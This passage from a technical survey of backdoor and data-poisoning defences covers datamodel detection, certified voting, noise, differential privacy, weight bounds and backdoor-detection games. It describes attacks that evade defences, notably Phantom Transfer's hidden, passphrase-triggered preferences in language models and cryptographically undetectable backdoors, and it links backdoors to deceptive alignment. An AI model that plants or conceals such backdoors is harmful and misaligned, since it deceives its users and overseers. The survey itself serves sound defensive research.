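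E[ f(z; S′) ] ≈ Σ w_z(i), summed over the examples i in S′.

If twenty marked emails each have a weight of 0.1 for a particular marked email, including all twenty in the training data raises that email's predicted margin by 2. The researchers estimate the weights by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear regression.

The weights also give the strength of any feature, which is an average over the examples in the feature's support. Each example contributes the average weight of the training examples with the feature minus the average weight of those without it. The second average is subtracted because the subsets have a fixed size, so including one more example with the feature means leaving out one without it.

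Finding the poison then means finding the group of examples that most strongly raise one another's margins. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if the datamodels are accurate enough, the group of size p that does this most strongly is exactly the poisoned set. Under their definition of strength, δ must exceed 2C·√ε·n^(1/4), where ε is the datamodels' mean squared error, n is the number of training examples and C is an unspecified constant. The paper's condition has an extra factor of p, which isn't needed because strength is an average. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n^(1/4) is about 15.

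Searching all possible groups is infeasible, and the owner doesn't know p. The practical version tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each. From each start, it swaps examples in and out of the group as long as this improves the total. An example scores highly if it ends up in many of the final groups, and small groups count for more. The owner deletes the highest-scoring 10% of the data and retrains the model.

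### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

For each of eight attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. The table gives two agreement scores. Each is the percentage chance that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one, so guessing would score 50 and a perfect ranking 100. The first score uses the true list of poisoned examples to calculate the trigger's effect on each image. The second comes from the search, which doesn't have that list.

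| Attack | Poisoned share | Score, poison known | Score, poison unknown | Accuracy on triggered images, before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. False labels | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 19.9% | 85.1% |
| 2. False labels | 5% | 60.9, then 99.3 | 92.3 | 12.9% | 83.1% |
| 3. False labels | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 49.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. False labels | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 10.7% | 83.7% |
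| 5. Clean labels, altered images | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean labels, altered images | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 41.9% | 84.8% |
| 7. Clean labels, trigger only | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| 8. Clean labels, trigger only | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 52.1% | 84.7% |

Removal reduced the attack success rate to between 0.8% and 3.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points in the first six experiments.

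Attack 2 scored only 60.9 because its backdoor was too easy to learn. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more no longer changed the margin, so the strength was close to zero even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Using subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, raised the score to 99.34. However, the researchers diagnosed the problem by plotting the margin against the number of poisoned examples, which an owner can't do. An owner could try several subset sizes, but each would require another 100,000 models.

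The high scores in the first column are limited evidence for the strongest-feature assumption. They show that the trigger affects poisoned images more than clean ones, but not that it is stronger than other features, such as antlers. The search is a better test because it could have selected another feature. Its worst score was 74.4, on attack 3, although removal still worked there. Perhaps deleting only part of the poison was enough to break an attack that had succeeded only half the time.

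Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better than the datamodel method on the first six attacks, leaving success rates below 1%. The datamodel method did better on the last two, in which the poisoned images were correctly labelled and changed only by adding the trigger. On attack 8, the success rate was 26.1% after Jin and colleagues' defence and 3.4% after the datamodel one. This fits the objection that clean-label poison can be compatible with clean data, though Jin and colleagues' defence stopped the more elaborate clean-label attacks, 5 and 6.

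Khaddaj and colleagues don't report testing their method on an unpoisoned dataset. The method deletes a fixed share of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned, so on clean data it would remove examples with the strongest natural features. It can clean a dataset that the owner already suspects is poisoned, but it doesn't establish that there was an attack.

Computation is another limit. Even with small networks that train in about 40 seconds, each experiment took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites this kind of heavy computation as a reason to use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a backdoored answer to the training examples behind it. When 5% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, a method based on internal representations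 found the poisoned ones almost perfectly, while gradient-based methods did poorly. But the owner can start tracing only after seeing a prompt set off the backdoor.

### Attacks that strain the assumption

In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that backdoors are always the strongest features and therefore easy to learn. They tracked the training loss for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that networks learned some of the poisoned examples faster than clean ones and others more slowly. This is good evidence against defences that rely on learning speed, such as Li and colleagues' method, which isolates the examples learned fastest. It is weaker evidence against Khaddaj and colleagues' formal assumption, which concerns how one more example affects the finished model. A backdoor could take many passes over the training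 data to learn and still depend sharply on the number of poisoned examples.

Their other finding is harder to reconcile with the assumption. They planted all seven backdoors at once, using about 8% of the data, and the network learned every one fairly well. Only one of several triggers with equal support can be the strongest, so the theorem doesn't cover the others. The search might still find several, since it combines many groups of different sizes, but Alex and colleagues didn't test this. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger failed completely when used alone but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside other attacks. A trigger's strength therefore depends on what else is in the training data.

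In the attacks of Qi and colleagues, the trigger's measured strength could be modest even when the attack works well. Khaddaj and colleagues measure strength on training examples, where these attacks use a weak trigger, but the attacker uses the full trigger at test time. Some triggered training examples also keep their true labels, and adding more mislabelled poison should lower the margin on those examples. The eight CIFAR-10 attacks don't include this kind, though some used a milder mismatch, with one of three marks in each training image and all three at test time.

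The assumption doesn't help when the influence is spread over the whole dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable fondness for it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference. With Reagan as the target, the attack success rate was 96% for one model, 74% for another and only 6% for a third. All three scored 0% after training on a control dataset made the same way but without the instruction to love the target.

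In these experiments every training example is poisoned, so there are no examples without the feature to compare with. None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the attack, including a filter given a full description of it and another model that rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on known poison had to identify answers as clean or as poisoned for one of four targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The defences also failed against a version in which the preference appears only after a passphrase. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the tampering, but they worked less well on the models with a passphrase.

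## Guarantees against every attack within a budget

The defences in the last section can fail when an attack breaks their assumptions about the trigger. A certificate needs only one assumption about the attacker, a limit on how far they can change the training data. It is a proof that a particular prediction stays the same for every poisoned set within that limit. If d is a distance between training sets and R is the budget, a certificate for an input x establishes that

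A(S′)(x) = A(S_P)(x) for every S′ with d(S′, S_P) ≤ R.

The owner can compute this from S_P alone. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the clean set S is one of the sets S′, so the model trained on S_P gives the same answer as one trained on S.

For a triggered input, this is clean agreement with no tolerance for error. It doesn't guarantee the right label. A photograph with a tennis ball pasted into it can get a valid certificate for the answer "tennis ball", because a clean-trained model would make the same mistake. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting defences of the kind described below stop a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

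Each certificate also applies to only one input. A certificate for an ordinary spam message doesn't cover the same message with the mark added, so the owner has to compute a new one for each email that arrives. Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate at a given budget, and they mostly measure it on ordinary inputs. The figure applies to triggered inputs only if the trigger doesn't disturb a model trained on clean data.

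### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and takes a vote among the classifiers. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, the function uses the sum of the pixel values. Since the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding or removing an image doesn't move any other image to a different part. It therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

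Suppose 50 classifiers look at a picture of a stop sign. Of these, 33 vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 5 for other signs. One changed vote can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 21 by two. After 10 such changes the leader is still ahead by 23 to 22, but after 11 it could lose by 22 to 23. The certificate is therefore 10 insertions or deletions. In general it is

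⌊(n_c − n_c′)/2⌋,

where n_c and n_c′ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the owner subtracts one from the gap first, which makes no difference here.

Replacing one image can count as two changes, because removing the old image may change one part and inserting the new one may change another. A certificate of 10 therefore covers only five replacements. This matters for attackers who alter examples in place, as in the set-ups of Khaddaj and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

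The proof requires each classifier to be a fixed function of the examples in its part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and use the part's number as the random seed. Knowing the seeds doesn't help an attacker who stays within the budget, because the certificate covers even the poison that would work best with those seeds.

Voting also helps in the spare-capacity example, where one well-chosen email was enough to backdoor the filter, however much clean mail the owner had. If the owner splits the mail into 50 parts, that email affects only one of 50 classifiers. If all 50 would otherwise block the marked message and ties go to "spam", the attacker needs a poisoned email in 26 parts. If the owner collects more clean mail and adds parts of the same size, the number of poisoned emails needed rises in proportion.

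But an attacker who exceeds the budget could backdoor all 50 parts. The vote for the wrong label would then be unanimous, and the formula would give that label a certificate of about 25, so a large certificate isn't evidence that the data are clean.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The "median certificate" in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

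| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Training time per part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 0.33 min |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.27 min |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.64 min |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 1.60 min |
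| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.49 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 0.58 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 0.30 min |

A certificate can't exceed k/2, so larger certificates need more parts, but more parts leave each classifier with less data. With 3,000 parts, each digit classifier trains on about 20 images and is right half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn from a few images, going from 50 to 250 parts lowers both the accuracy and the median certificate.

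Training all 3,000 digit classifiers takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers take about 75 minutes. The owner also has to run every classifier on each new input.

### Adding noise to the training data

*RAB* assumes a limit on the size of the triggers in the training data as well as their number. The method adds random Gaussian noise to every training input, trains a model on the noisy data, repeats this many times with fresh noise and combines the models' predictions by vote. If the trigger is faint compared with the noise, the noisy training sets look almost the same with and without it, so the vote can't change much.

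Let δ_i be the change that the trigger makes to training example i, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the leading label gets at least a share p_A of the vote and every other label gets at most p_B. The prediction is then the same with and without the triggers if

√(Σ‖δ_i‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r examples, the left-hand side is √r·‖δ‖, so the largest trigger covered shrinks as 1/√r.

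With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the right-hand side is 1.28. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the single bright pixel in the first digit experiments has size 1, so the certificate covers it on one training image but not on two. If the attacker poisons 50 images, the certificate covers only triggers smaller than 0.18. Covering the bright pixel on 50 images at the same vote shares would take a σ above 5.5, which is enough noise to hide the digits.

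The guarantee compares two training sets that differ only in the triggers, so both have the same number of examples and the same labels, including any false ones from the attacker. In the spam example, the comparison filter trains on the 50 spam messages without the mark but still labelled "not spam". The guarantee therefore amounts to clean agreement with the clean-trained filter A(S) only if the attacker changed no labels. *RAB* acknowledges that its models can still be vulnerable to attacks that only change labels.

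The trigger on the test input can be any size, because both models receive the same triggered input. The bound therefore applies even when the attacker trains with a faint trigger and uses a stronger one at test time, as Qi and colleagues did.

*RAB* also proves that no larger bound can be derived from vote shares alone. For any triggers that exceed this bound, some learning method with the same vote shares would change its answer. A larger certificate would require more information about how the model learns.

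Levine and Feizi object that the limit applies to the total change across the whole training set. They note that the largest certificate *RAB* reported on a task with 13,007 images of two digits was 2 pixels. The method also takes a lot of computation for neural networks, because each voting model trains on a noisy copy of the full dataset. The owner estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models, so the certificate holds only with high probability. For k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, *RAB* gives an efficient algorithm that computes the vote exactly.

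### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised training algorithm that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Since a poisoned example is also one item of data, the same property limits poisoning. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set M of possible models,

Pr[ A(S) ∈ M ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(S′) ∈ M ].

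Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to k poisoned examples by changing one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε), a property known as group privacy. With k = 4 and ε = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Adding, removing or replacing an example counts as a single change here.

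In the earlier notation, the guarantee is p_P(x) ≤ e^(kε) · p_S(x), where p_P(x) and p_S(x) are the shares of training runs, on poisoned and clean data respectively, in which a triggered input x gets the target answer. With ε = 0.5, if a filter trained on clean data lets a marked message through in 1% of runs, four poisoned emails can raise that to at most 7.4%. The bound holds for every input and every trigger, however large. It also applies to any behaviour of the model, so it doesn't need a fixed list of labels.

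The bound depends heavily on the clean baseline. Suppose the clean-trained filter already lets the message through in 40% of runs, as in the misleading-trigger case. Multiplying by 7.4 gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. Applying the same inequality to the opposite outcome gives a slightly tighter limit. The share of runs that block the message can fall from 60% to no lower than 8.1%, so up to 91.9% could let it through.

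The protection also weakens quickly as k grows. For 50 poisoned emails and ε = 0.5, the factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Keeping it at 7.4 would require ε = 0.04, and a smaller ε generally means more noise in training and a less accurate model.

Ma and colleagues state the result using the attacker's expected loss, a non-negative number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. Reducing it to 1/τ of its original value takes at least (ln τ)/ε changes. With ε = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 24 changes. The attacks they tried reduced the loss by less than the bound allows, which may mean that private training resists poisoning better than the theorem guarantees, or that stronger attacks exist.

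Most private training of neural networks satisfies a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. This constant also accumulates as k grows, so for k = 4 and ε = 0.5, the limit on p_P(x) becomes 7.4·p_S(x) + 9.8·δ. Under this condition, an attacker with enough poisoned data might reduce the expected cost to zero, which is impossible under the stronger condition.

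### Covering the trigger as well as the poison

The certificates so far compare two models on the same triggered input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a stronger definition, in which training and prediction together are (R, ρ)-robust at S and x if the prediction stays the same for every training set within distance R of S and every test input within distance ρ of x. This compares the poison-trained filter on a marked email with the clean-trained filter on the unmarked one. If the clean-trained filter classifies the unmarked email correctly, the poison-trained filter must classify the marked one correctly, provided the mark doesn't change the correct label. The definition therefore guarantees correctness where clean agreement doesn't, but only for triggers no larger than ρ.

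One way to meet it is to combine voting over N parts with Gaussian noise on the test input. Suppose there are two labels, and the leading one gets a share p of the answers, averaged over the classifiers and the noise. The paper's result then certifies the answer if

(1 − R/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p − R/N)/(1 − R/N) ) − ρ/σ ) > 1/2.

When ρ = 0, this condition reduces to Levine and Feizi's rule that R must be less than half the gap in votes. For p = 0.9 and no poisoned examples, the guarantee covers triggers of length up to 1.28σ. If the attacker can also add five examples to a training set split into 50 parts, the limit falls to 1.08σ.

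The paper applies the same approach to DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network privately. At each step, DP-SGD caps the influence of every example and adds noise to the update. The analysis computes the privacy loss numerically for each combination of added and removed examples, instead of relying on a single ε and δ. This gave larger certificates than earlier work on the same training method. One earlier analysis had left out part of the effect of changing several examples at once, so the paper corrected it before comparing results.

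The experiments used ResNet-18 on the digits and CIFAR-10. Voting used 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 200 on the digits, and private training made 8 to 10 passes through the data. The owner has to train many private models to estimate the vote, and the paper reports a loss of accuracy. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The certificates cover poison in the digits or CIFAR-10 images but not in the ImageNet data.

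### Bounding the weights during training

The methods above get their guarantees by changing how the model learns. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses a single model trained in nearly the usual way. For each weight, the method calculates an interval that contains the weight's final value under every allowed poisoned set. If the model predicts the same label for an input with every combination of weights in those intervals, no attack within the budget can change that prediction.

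As an example, suppose the spam filter with weights (1, 0, w₃) starts with w₃ at zero and the other two weights stay fixed. Each email's gradient is the push it gives to the weights, and the owner clips it to a length of at most 1. Each training step averages the gradients of 100 emails and changes w₃ by 0.1 times the average push on w₃. Clean emails don't push w₃. If at most two emails in each batch are poisoned, the average push on w₃ lies between −0.02 and 0.02, so w₃ moves by at most 0.002 per step. The marked message (−0.8, 0.3, 5) gets through only if w₃ exceeds 0.16, so the filter blocks it for the first 80 steps whatever the poisoned emails contain. With two poisoned emails in batches of 1,000, the guarantee lasts 800 steps.

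In a real network, poisoned examples from earlier steps change the weights, which changes the gradients of the clean examples. So at each step, the method considers every weight setting within the current intervals and every way of poisoning the current batch. It needs clipping only if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples. The budget applies to each batch, so a limit of 10 allows up to 10 poisoned examples in every batch.

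The intervals are wider than necessary because the calculation treats each weight separately and uses the poisoned examples that would move it furthest, although no single attack could do this to every weight at once. Useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with network depth, and they are weaker with many labels than with two.

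Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on retinal scans, using a small network with two convolutional layers and a final layer of 100 units. They first trained it on scans that excluded one disease, then retrained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The attacker could give false labels to some of the new scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until the attacker could falsify about 600 labels per batch, or 10%. This is a much larger share than the voting guarantees cover on CIFAR-10, but the task had only two labels and the guarantee assumes the original network was clean.

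For backdoors, the attacker can also change each pixel of the test image by the same amount ε as in training. At ε = 0.009, certified accuracy was below 50% even without poison. The main weakness was therefore the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, which a certificate for training data can't fix.

The analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and needs only one model. In a comparison on handwritten digits with false labels, it never did better than Levine and Feizi's method, which used 3,000 models.

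### Exact answers for very small models

A method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it gives a guarantee whenever one exists. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" only for methods that are both, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. The weight intervals are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify a prediction, an attack may exist or the bounds may be too loose. The paper also applies the same intervals to the problems of removing someone's data from a trained model and limiting what a prediction reveals about one person.

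*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives the first general method for gradient-based training that is both sound and complete. It expresses the attack and the training as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changes it, equations describe every update to the weights, and the objective is to maximise the damage to the final model. Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and the solver also computes an upper bound that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds meet, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate.

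The method has so far worked only on very small problems. The three training sets had 80, 100 and 320 examples, and every model was a single linear layer. On the set of 100, the solver proved the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

Even so, the results show how loose the earlier bounds can be. The incomplete methods guaranteed only 0% test accuracy in all of these experiments, partly because those methods are suited to larger datasets. The exact answers apply to one random seed, because they assume a known starting point and a known order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues explain how to extend the method to backdoors by letting the attacker change the test inputs too, but their experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy and on the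 training process.

### Small budgets and lost accuracy

The CIFAR-10 results support Khaddaj and colleagues' objection that certificates can cover only a little poison at competitive accuracy. Levine and Feizi's median certificate on this dataset covers nine insertions or deletions, which amounts to only four replacements because each replacement is one deletion and one insertion. The eight attacks in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments altered between 750 and 5,000 images. Levine and Feizi's vote was also right on only 70% of ordinary images, while Jordan's undefended networks averaged 94%, although part of that difference comes from the choice of network.

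*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the limit may come from the task rather than from voting. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no learner can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. For a task that needs 1,000 clean examples, a learner trained on 50,000 could tolerate at most roughly 50 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among the most data-efficient classifiers is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to get larger certificates is to find classifiers that learn from less data.

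A second method from Levine and Feizi supports this. It assumes the attacker can change labels but not images, so every classifier can use features learned from the whole unlabelled training set. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each classifier sees about 50 labels and is right 76% of the time, compared with 23% without the shared features. The vote is right on 89% of images, and the median certificate is 392 changed labels. The method doesn't protect against backdoors that add a mark to training images, because the shared features would then come from poisoned images. But its results show how much more data-efficient classifiers could help.

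*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and uses each example to train several classifiers, which gives larger certificates than using each example to train only one.

Certified budgets are lower bounds on how much poisoning a model can resist. An ensemble certified against nine poisoned images may resist many more in practice, so a small certificate doesn't prove that the model is weak. But the model's owner has no guarantee against an attack that exceeds the certified budget.

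In the spam example, a certificate against 50 added emails needs a lead of at least 100 votes. If the owner splits the 10,000 emails into 200 parts, about three-quarters of the classifiers have to agree on a message's label, and each classifier is trained on only 50 emails.

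## Definitions that let the attacker alter the model itself

Certificates against poisoned data don't protect an owner who downloads a finished model, because whoever made it could have edited its weights directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves the training set out of its definition. The attacker replaces one function with another from the same class, and the two must agree on almost all inputs.

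In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model will detect. Christiano and colleagues change the defender's task to detection at run time, where the defender has the model and a single input and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor.

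### The game

The definition is a game between an attacker and a defender, played with a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. This function is ε-valid if Pr[ f*(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).
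4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender wins by accepting the original pair or rejecting the backdoored one. It also wins a backdoored round if f* isn't ε-valid. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender sees the full description of the function it is given and can draw more random inputs from D, labelled by that function, but never sees the other function.

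Under this definition, the trigger in the spam example is one whole message, not a mark that the attacker can add to any message. The backdoor may work perfectly, since f* is wrong at x* by definition. The resistance comes from combining the filter with a detector. Because there are only two possible answers, a defender who recognises the trigger also knows what the original filter would have answered, so the combination achieves clean agreement on that message.

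The defender's confidence is measured with a fair coin deciding whether it sees an ordinary input or a trigger, so triggers make up about half the inputs. A defender with 99% confidence could raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs and miss 1% of triggers. If only one email in 10,000 were a trigger, this defender would raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger.

### Thresholds on a line

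Suppose each email has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and each filter in the class blocks emails that score at or above its threshold. The original filter's threshold is 0.5, and ε is 1%.

If the trigger has a score of 0.8, the original filter blocks it. To let it through, the attacker must raise the threshold above 0.8, which isn't valid because it changes the answer for 30% of emails. The attacker has a valid replacement only if the trigger's score is between about 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who accepts everything therefore always wins with the original filter and loses at most 2% of the time with the backdoored one, for an overall confidence of 99%. Another distribution of scores wouldn't help the attacker, because the emails whose answers can change make up at most ε of the mail on each side of the threshold.

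For this class, the defender could do equally well even if the attacker chose the trigger. A valid replacement moves the threshold past the trigger but changes at most 1% of answers, so at most 1% of ordinary mail lies between the trigger and the new threshold. If the defender rejects all emails within that distance on either side of the new threshold, it catches every valid trigger and rejects at most 2% of ordinary mail.

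Other classes can be defended only because the trigger x* is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. Suppose there are N equally likely messages and each filter blocks exactly one of them. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, the original filter could block x* and the backdoored one could block some other random message. In both cases the defender would receive a filter that blocks one random message, together with an unrelated random message, and could only guess. In the actual game, the attacker must choose f first, so changing the answer at x* almost always means making the filter block x*. The original filter blocks an ordinary message with probability only 1/N, so the defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether the filter blocks the message it received.

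*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which compares several such games, also notes that defence is easier here because the attacker cannot influence the trigger.

### Defence with unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility that also bounds memorization capacity. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the defender can guarantee is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/d.

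The upper limit comes from classes flexible enough to hide a change. Suppose 100 newsletters each make up 0.5% of the mail, one standard message makes up the other half, and the class includes every possible labelling of the newsletters. The attacker labels the newsletters at random and, if the trigger is one of them, reverses its label. This is allowed when ε = 0.5%, and the result looks like any other random labelling. The defender can only guess about the newsletters, so even a method that is always right about the standard message wins at most 75% of the time.

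For the lower limit, the defender relearns the function:

1. Draw a small random sample of inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use the sample to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat many times with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the function received.

With ε = 1%, the proof uses samples of 20 inputs. The original and backdoored functions agree on all 20 with probability at least 82%, so most samples have the same labels the original would have given. Larger samples would allow better predictions but would more often include inputs where the backdoor changes the answer. Balancing these two effects gives an error of order dε. As in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the vote works because the attacker's changes affect only a minority of the voters.

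The constants in the general guarantee are loose. For thresholds, where d = 1, it gives 85% at ε = 1%, well below the 99% from accepting everything. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) explanation of the paper, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would beat guessing only if the two functions differed on fewer than about one input in 30 billion. ARC adds that learning can work better than VC bounds predict, which would help the defence because it uses learning.

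### Defence with limited computing time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win in time polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ, provided ε is less than 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p.

Efficient defendability is connected to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right, for any labelling function in the class and any input distribution. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions in the vote. Thresholds are easily shown to be efficiently PAC learnable. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025)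 gives the number of examples they require as order (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is now the learner's error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For 1% error with 99% confidence, that is about 900, ignoring constants.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a class can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid replacement and the defender can accept everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn a random function from examples. The proof assumes that programs can consult a shared source of random answers, and the class is artificial.

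Decision trees are a more natural example where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions on the input's path. Two trees that disagree at x* also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. The change is valid only if those inputs are rare, so at least one of the two paths must be long. A random input seldom takes a long path in the original tree, so the long path is usually in the backdoored one. For trees with up to 100 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects any input whose path has 14 or more different questions, and this works for ε below one in 100 million. The defence needs one evaluation of the tree and no extra samples.

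Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its behaviour, and it is called indistinguishability obfuscation if no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten forms of two programs with the same size and identical behaviour.

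The attacker in the proof changes the circuit's output on one of its 2ⁿ inputs, and the obfuscation hides the change, so an efficient defender does barely better than chance. The efficient defender is limited by computing time rather than by information, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because 2⁻ⁿ is far smaller than 1/d for these circuits.

I don't think we can infer much from this about how often ordinary models defeat run-time detection. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, though trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes existing backdoor constructions based on indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical.

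### Applying the result to poisoned data

To apply the game to data poisoning, let f be the clean-trained model A(S) and f* the poison-trained model A(S_P). A defence that wins the game then works however many examples the attacker poisoned, provided that both models belong to F, they disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D, and the trigger is a random draw from D that the attacker learns only after f is fixed.

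The condition on the trigger excludes most of the attacks described so far. Ordinary mail never contains the attacker's mark, so a marked message isn't a random draw from ordinary mail. Including marked spam in D doesn't solve this, because a backdoor that lets all marked spam through is valid only if marked spam makes up at most ε of D, and a random trigger is then marked spam with probability at most ε. The game is closer to an attack without a mark, in which the attacker wants one particular ordinary message to get through.

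The relearning defence might still catch marked spam. In the example with one unused weight, a filter relearned from ordinary mail could leave that weight at zero and block the marked message, which would reveal the disagreement. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it covers predictions only for inputs drawn from D.

Chance differences between training runs are another difficulty. By the earlier estimate, two image classifiers trained on clean data disagree on about 5.6% of inputs. If A(S) and A(S_P) disagree that often, the general guarantee is no better than guessing, even with d = 1.

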